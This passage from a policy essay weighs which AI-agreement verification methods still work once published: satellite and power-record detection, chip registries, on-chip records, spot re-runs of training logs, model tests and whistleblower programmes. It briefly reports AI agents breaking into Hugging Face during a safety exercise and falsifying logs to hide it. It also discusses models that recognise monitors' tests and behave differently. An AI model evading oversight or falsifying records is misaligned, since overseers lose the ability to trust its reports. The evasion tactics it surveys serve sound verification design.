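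Researchers could date the first use of a tactic by checking a random sample of tankers in old images and AIS records for false identities, including ships that no investigator suspected. If laundered identities turned up in 2015, neither the 2017 bans nor anything published since could have caused the first cases.

Testimony and phone messages would help establish motives. Courts and police have held crews and phones from seized ships, and brokers arranged many of the transfers on WeChat. A message telling a captain to keep his transponder on because buyers had begun to check, or one complaining about a patrol plane, would be better evidence of motive than any sequence of dates.

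The most useful comparison would be between ships that monitors named and similar ships that they knew about but had not yet named. The Panel's files should contain both, along with the dates of its private letters. Suppose that named tankers were silent for 40 per cent of their time at sea in the six months before a report and 60 per cent in the six months after it, while unnamed tankers went from 40 to 55 per cent. Naming a ship would then account for only about 5 of the 20 points, and something else would have affected the whole fleet. The comparison would miss any effect on smugglers who changed their behaviour after reading about someone else's ship. A monitor could measure that effect by publishing its method in one year and the names of ships in another.

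## Which AI detection methods would still work once published

No AI agreement has a monitoring body yet, so researchers can't study how AI developers react to a published detection method as they can with tanker captains. By late November 2026 governments had agreed only to hold talks, share warnings and consider a new institution.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The passages it quotes from the two governments' announcements do not provide for inspectors. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

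President Trump also signed an accord that month with executives of leading AI companies. The companies agreed to work with outside auditors, but according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method.

Twenty-two leaders urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. In November Canada joined a non-binding, French-led declaration on early warnings and information sharing. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa says such promises fail without "people to do the follow-ups". The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal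 meeting on AI for 15 December. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is still unsettled who could enforce any rules.

### What a monitor could check

The AI detection methods are proposals that no monitor has tried against a government determined to cheat. Most rely on tracking computing power. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few factories, so a monitor has something physical to look for.

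Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into finding hidden data centres, tracking new chips and checking what known chips do. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations, which can then be done at smaller sites that are harder to find.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that disclosing the technical details of a monitor's methods can let outsiders test them and both sides trust them. But the details could also help a government or company fool the monitor, especially if there has been too little time to fix the weaknesses. The paper suggests that the best approach may be to open some details to public checking and keep others confidential, but it doesn't specify which.

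Violators can already read a good deal about detection methods and their limits, and a new monitor could not make that information secret again. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and includes a table of general ways to evade half of them. Koopmanschap and Barten published the approximate facility size below which satellites stop being useful.

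### Satellite images and electricity records

Analysts recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment, which removes the heat its chips produce. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign becomes harder to detect as a site gets smaller. They measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column below shows how many sites of each size a violator would need to hide 100,000 H100s.

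| Chips on site | Power | What the cooling looks like | Sites for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 1,000 |

Joshua Clymer's program for classifying buildings in satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. He published the code, so a violator can see roughly how small a data centre must be to escape open detection. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on this one analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites.

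Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has published its methods for finding large AI facilities, and nothing in them would help an owner hide a 100-megawatt building. Its researchers look for likely sites in public sources and earlier research, then check them against permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, or 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, so the other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden.

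Someone who has read all this would keep each site small, as smugglers did when they used boats without IMO numbers. Doing so adds costs here too, because each site needs its own building, power connection, staff and data links. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery, a monitor would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of a hundred sites, compared with 18 per cent for ten. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and the real chance per site would fall as the sites shrank. Dispersal is also getting cheaper, because researchers are learning to train models over slower connections.

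The other response is to hide a large site. Wasil and colleagues mention, in general terms, concealing the building or its heat. Baker and colleagues point out that concealment takes more people. For example, a government that wanted an underwater data centre might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and an employee there might reveal the project. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

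Monitors can also use electricity records to find data centres. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Pilz and Heim, whose estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough to check individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the American government has identified 137 of them. A violator who learns that analysts look for steady loads can disguise a data centre as a cryptocurrency mine, but he could have guessed this without reading the published method. Getting the records is harder for the monitor, because they belong to utilities in the country under suspicion.

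On balance, a monitor loses little by publishing how it reads images and power records, and it gains help from groups like Epoch. Publishing its exact detection limits would do more harm, because a violator who knows the smallest site the monitor can find knows how large a site it can build without being found. Clymer's limit is already public, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say this is hard to estimate from public information. A government that shares such findings with a monitor has good reason to insist that they stay secret.

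### Chip sales and locations

Many owners sell old tankers, and anyone with a few million dollars can buy one, but advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this concentration to build a directory of owners:

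1. Monitors at each factory count the chips it produces.
2. They follow the chips through cutting, packaging and sale, and if a batch disappears, its last holder is responsible.
3. The directory links each chip's permanent identification number to its owner, who must report resales and losses.
4. Inspectors pick numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips.

A violator who reads this procedure learns that he must get chips without appearing in the directory. He could use front companies, as tanker owners did, or divert chips in transit. But if the monitor's factory counts are complete, someone will be unable to account for each diverted chip. Making the chips in secret is unrealistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently hide a factory able to produce them.

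The procedure is weakest for chips bought before it began. Epoch could match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A violator would know that these chips are the safest to use even if the method were not published.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that could help prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away. Unlike a crew falsifying an AIS signal, a smuggler who knows exactly how the check works cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive faster than light allows. To fake the location, he would have to extract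 the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies and put it in a device nearer the server, so the check depends on the chip's security. The paper recommends investigating suspicious results and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for methods that a later AI agreement might need.

Publishing the procedure would help honest companies, since a reseller who knows that every chip has a registered owner can check before buying. The directory is more sensitive because it shows how much computing power each company has and where. A rival could use this information to compete, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider the risk of targeting tolerable, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The monitor could share the directory among the governments in the agreement and let resellers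 look up single chips.

### Records kept by the chips

Tracking a chip does not show what its owner does with it, so Shavit proposed that chips keep records of their own work. A chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would save a fingerprint of whatever part of an AI model was in the chip's memory, while the developer would keep the model data itself. An inspector could later read the fingerprint from the chip, ask the developer for the matching data and demand an account of the training that produced it.

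The firmware has to make these records at random moments, because a developer who knew when the next one was due could swap in a harmless model just before it and swap the real one back afterwards. The monitor can announce that chips make a record about once every ten days, but not the exact times.

Publishing the design shows a violator which parts of the chip to attack, and he has unlimited time alone with chips he owns. Hardware security features have a mixed record at best, according to Baker and colleagues. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security products. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

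Breaking a chip costs a violator much less than that, but it risks exposing him. Shavit argued that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that inspectors could see, especially if its packaging shows signs of tampering. The violator would have to tamper with nearly every chip in a prohibited training run, because inspectors might pick any of them.

Security engineers mostly favour open designs, for the reason Kerckhoffs gave for ciphers. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues mentioned a hardware laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, which is easier to study. Open designs also have a political advantage, because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a sealed device from the other that might spy on it or shut down its chips. For equipment attached to another country's chips, Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs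 that all parties have examined.

The best argument for secrecy is that if the monitor publishes a flaw it cannot fix in chips already in use, every owner learns how to cheat. The monitor would do better to publish the design before manufacture and withhold any flaws found later until it can fix them. It must always keep secret the keys that let chips prove their identity.

Separate sensors can measure how much power a data centre's chips use, and monitors can compare this with the work the owner has declared. The owner will eventually learn the sensors' margin of error. If it is 5 per cent, he can hide a prohibited job that uses less than 5 per cent of the power. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and recommend such sensors only where a small amount of undeclared work would do little harm.

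### Re-running parts of the training

When developers train a model, they can save copies of it at intervals, along with the data and settings they used between one copy and the next. A monitor can then check the log without repeating the whole run, which would cost as much as the original. Shavit's version works roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer records fingerprints of the data and settings that it plans to use.
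2. During training it saves copies of the model.
3. It gives the monitor fingerprints of the finished log.
4. The monitor picks segments of the log by lot.
5. The developer loads those segments onto a small set of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection.
6. The chips repeat each segment from its starting copy, and the monitor checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small errors.

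The monitor never sees the model or the data. It learns only whether the log passed.

Suppose a developer has falsified 5 per cent of the segments to hide prohibited training. One random check has a 95 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 20 checks all miss is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the monitor has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. With 60 checks, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

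| Share of segments that are false | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Publishing the procedure doesn't change these figures as long as the draw stays secret, like the schedule in a shipment inspection. The monitor has to keep the draw secret only until the developer hands over the log's fingerprints, because after that the developer can't alter the log unnoticed.

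The table assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Publication could weaken that assumption by helping a developer make fakes that pass the test. If half of the fakes pass, 60 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching one, and the monitor needs about 120 checks to get back to 95 per cent, while if all of them pass, extra checks don't help.

This is a real possibility, because Shavit adapted the procedure from a method for proving who had trained a model, and researchers later published ways of fooling that method. He wanted a test that would cost more to fool than a violator was willing to pay, perhaps more than the training itself, but left it as an open problem. In the meantime, he thought the monitor had an advantage because a developer must commit to a log before knowing how the monitor will examine it. Monitors could therefore build up secret collections of tests,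 "much as the IAEA does not disclose all its methods", which might deter even a developer who can beat every published test.

Relying only on secret tests would be a mistake, though. Outsiders found the weaknesses in the original method because its designers had published it, and a company that failed a secret test would reasonably dispute the result. The monitor could publish its main test and keep a few others secret. It could also keep the sealed logs and run better tests on them years later, as Olympic laboratories do with urine samples.

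Logs can also be false without the developer's knowledge. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A monitor should therefore not rely on records that the AI system could have edited, which is a reason to have separate hardware keep them.

Random checks also determine how many chips inspectors have to visit. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a month on a prohibited run. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 1,000 hold at least one record of the run. A chip picked at random from all 100,000 then has a 0.95 per cent chance of holding a record of the run, so inspectors need to examine 242 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

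Shavit made a similar estimate for the whole world. He assumed 10 million chips and wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching any prohibited run of about 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections each, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips would double the number of inspectors on the same assumptions. Shavit published the formula, and a violator who works through it learns mainly that a large run is hard to hide.

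### Working just below a published limit

A developer who knows a fixed limit can plan around it without breaking any rule. Most proposals set the limit in FLOP, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared ban training above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the lowest of these, a developer could stop at 99 per cent of the limit and still comply.

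The number has to be public, like an emissions limit, but the agreement can make it less useful to stop just short of the line:

- It can require monitoring well below the ban. The strictest proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors it from 10²², so a developer just under the ban is still under inspection.
- It can count later training. A developer might otherwise stop below the limit, declare the model finished and continue next month. Shavit suggested requiring every run to start from random values that the monitor can verify, so that nobody can present one long run as several short ones.
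- It can build in a margin. Shavit's sampling reliably catches only runs of at least twice the limit that the monitor enforces, so he proposed enforcing half the real one.

The monitor could also inspect a random share of runs below every limit. A developer whose run reached 99 per cent of a limit would then not know whether the monitor would examine its log.

The limit would still go out of date. If better algorithms halve the calculations needed for a given capability each year, after three years a developer who stays at 10²⁴ FLOP can build what used to take eight times as much. The parties to the agreement would have to lower the limit regularly, which would extend it to more companies and smaller sites. Nuclear limits don't have this problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

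### Tests of finished models

A monitor can also test a model directly, for instance by checking whether it gives useful help with building a biological weapon. Such tests are the easiest of these methods to defeat after publication. A developer who has the questions can train the model to answer them harmlessly, and it would then pass the test with its other abilities intact. This would cost far less than building a hundred small data centres.

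Secret questions help only if the developer can't recognise a test. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might identify the monitor's requests by their wording or the internet address they come from, and have the model behave differently. They propose running the tests on trusted chips instead. The developer would load the model, the monitor would load the questions, and neither could read what the other had loaded. The chips would release only a short result, such as pass or fail, so the monitor couldn't use its questions to copy the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried an early form of this with the AI company Anthropic.

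Developers, like carmakers, need to know what the tests measure and what score counts as a failure. Outside experts also need enough detail to judge whether a test is good, because a model can pass a poor test and still be dangerous. The monitor could publish the subjects, the scoring and some sample questions, keep the rest secret, and release old questions once it has replaced them.

Even a perfect test examines only the model that the developer submits, and the developer could secretly use a different one. The monitor would need logs and chip records to show that the two are the same. If it has published a weak method for checking those records, keeping the test questions secret won't make the result reliable.

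### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large AI project involves many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out some people who would notice a prohibited project, such as those who build and maintain the data centres.

A whistleblower programme has to be public to work, since employees need to know what counts as a violation, how to report it and what protection they will get. Wasil and colleagues cite an American securities fraud programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An employer who reads these terms learns only that his staff have a reason to report him.

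A government could respond by using a small team of loyal people and watching them closely. This would slow the project down, though less than it once did, because AI systems can do more of the work. It could also stop employees from contacting the monitor. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular face-to-face meetings between employees and the monitor. If everyone has to attend one, the employer can't tell from the schedule who reported something.

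The monitor must keep secret the informants' names and any detail that would identify them. If only four people knew about a data centre, even saying that the tip came from an insider may identify the informant. The monitor can use such a tip to decide where to send inspectors, then base its published finding on what they see. This works only where the monitor has a right to inspect, which the UN Panel of Experts lacked.

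Insiders would matter more if an agreement restricted research as well as large training runs, because small experiments might leave no big data centre to photograph. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions and puts those that could reveal covert projects in a separate group. An organiser of a covert project can read the list too.

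### Where the comparison with shipping fails

The North Korean record is most useful for judging detection methods that work from a distance. Smugglers turned to smaller vessels and sheltered waters, and AI developers avoiding a monitor would have similar reasons to use smaller buildings and choose countries outside the agreement.

But a data centre can't leave and return repainted under a new registration, as the Kingsway did. Its owner can change the company name, but the building, power lines and cooling plant stay where they are. The owner could move the chips at great expense, but if the directory works, each chip would keep the same number. Publishing how analysts identified a data centre therefore helps its owner avoid detection much less than the same kind of report helps a shipowner.

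AI monitors might also be allowed inside data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but they argue that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for them. An inspector who can count the chips in a hall depends less on methods that a violator could learn to beat. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only what is technically possible, so they leave open whether governments would grant such access.

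Ship trackers could usually publish their evidence, because anyone may photograph a tanker's deck and the picture reveals no trade secrets. An AI monitor with access to a training log could not reproduce it in an annex the way the Panel reproduced shipowners' letters, because the log contains the data and techniques a company's business depends on. The monitor might instead publish its finding, its procedure and a fingerprint of the sealed log. Governments that weren't allowed to open the log would have to trust the reviewers who were, which makes it more important that anyone can examine the procedure.

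The largest difference is that catching an AI violator a year later may not undo much. A tanker carries one cargo at a time, so a port that refuses it next month still prevents a delivery. A finished AI model is a file, and Shavit noted that its owner can copy it undetectably and that others may be able to run it on ordinary consumer hardware. Testing the stored logs again would still expose the violator, but it wouldn't recover the model.

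This makes early detection more important to an AI monitor than it was to the Panel, and it makes any disclosure that delays detection more harmful, even if the delay is only a few months. Shavit proposed enforcing a fraction of the real limit and inspecting chips continuously, so that a prohibited run shows up in the records before it is finished. If a run would take 100 days to reach the real limit and the monitor enforces a quarter of that limit, chips begin to hold incriminating records around day 25, and inspectors then have 75 days to find one.
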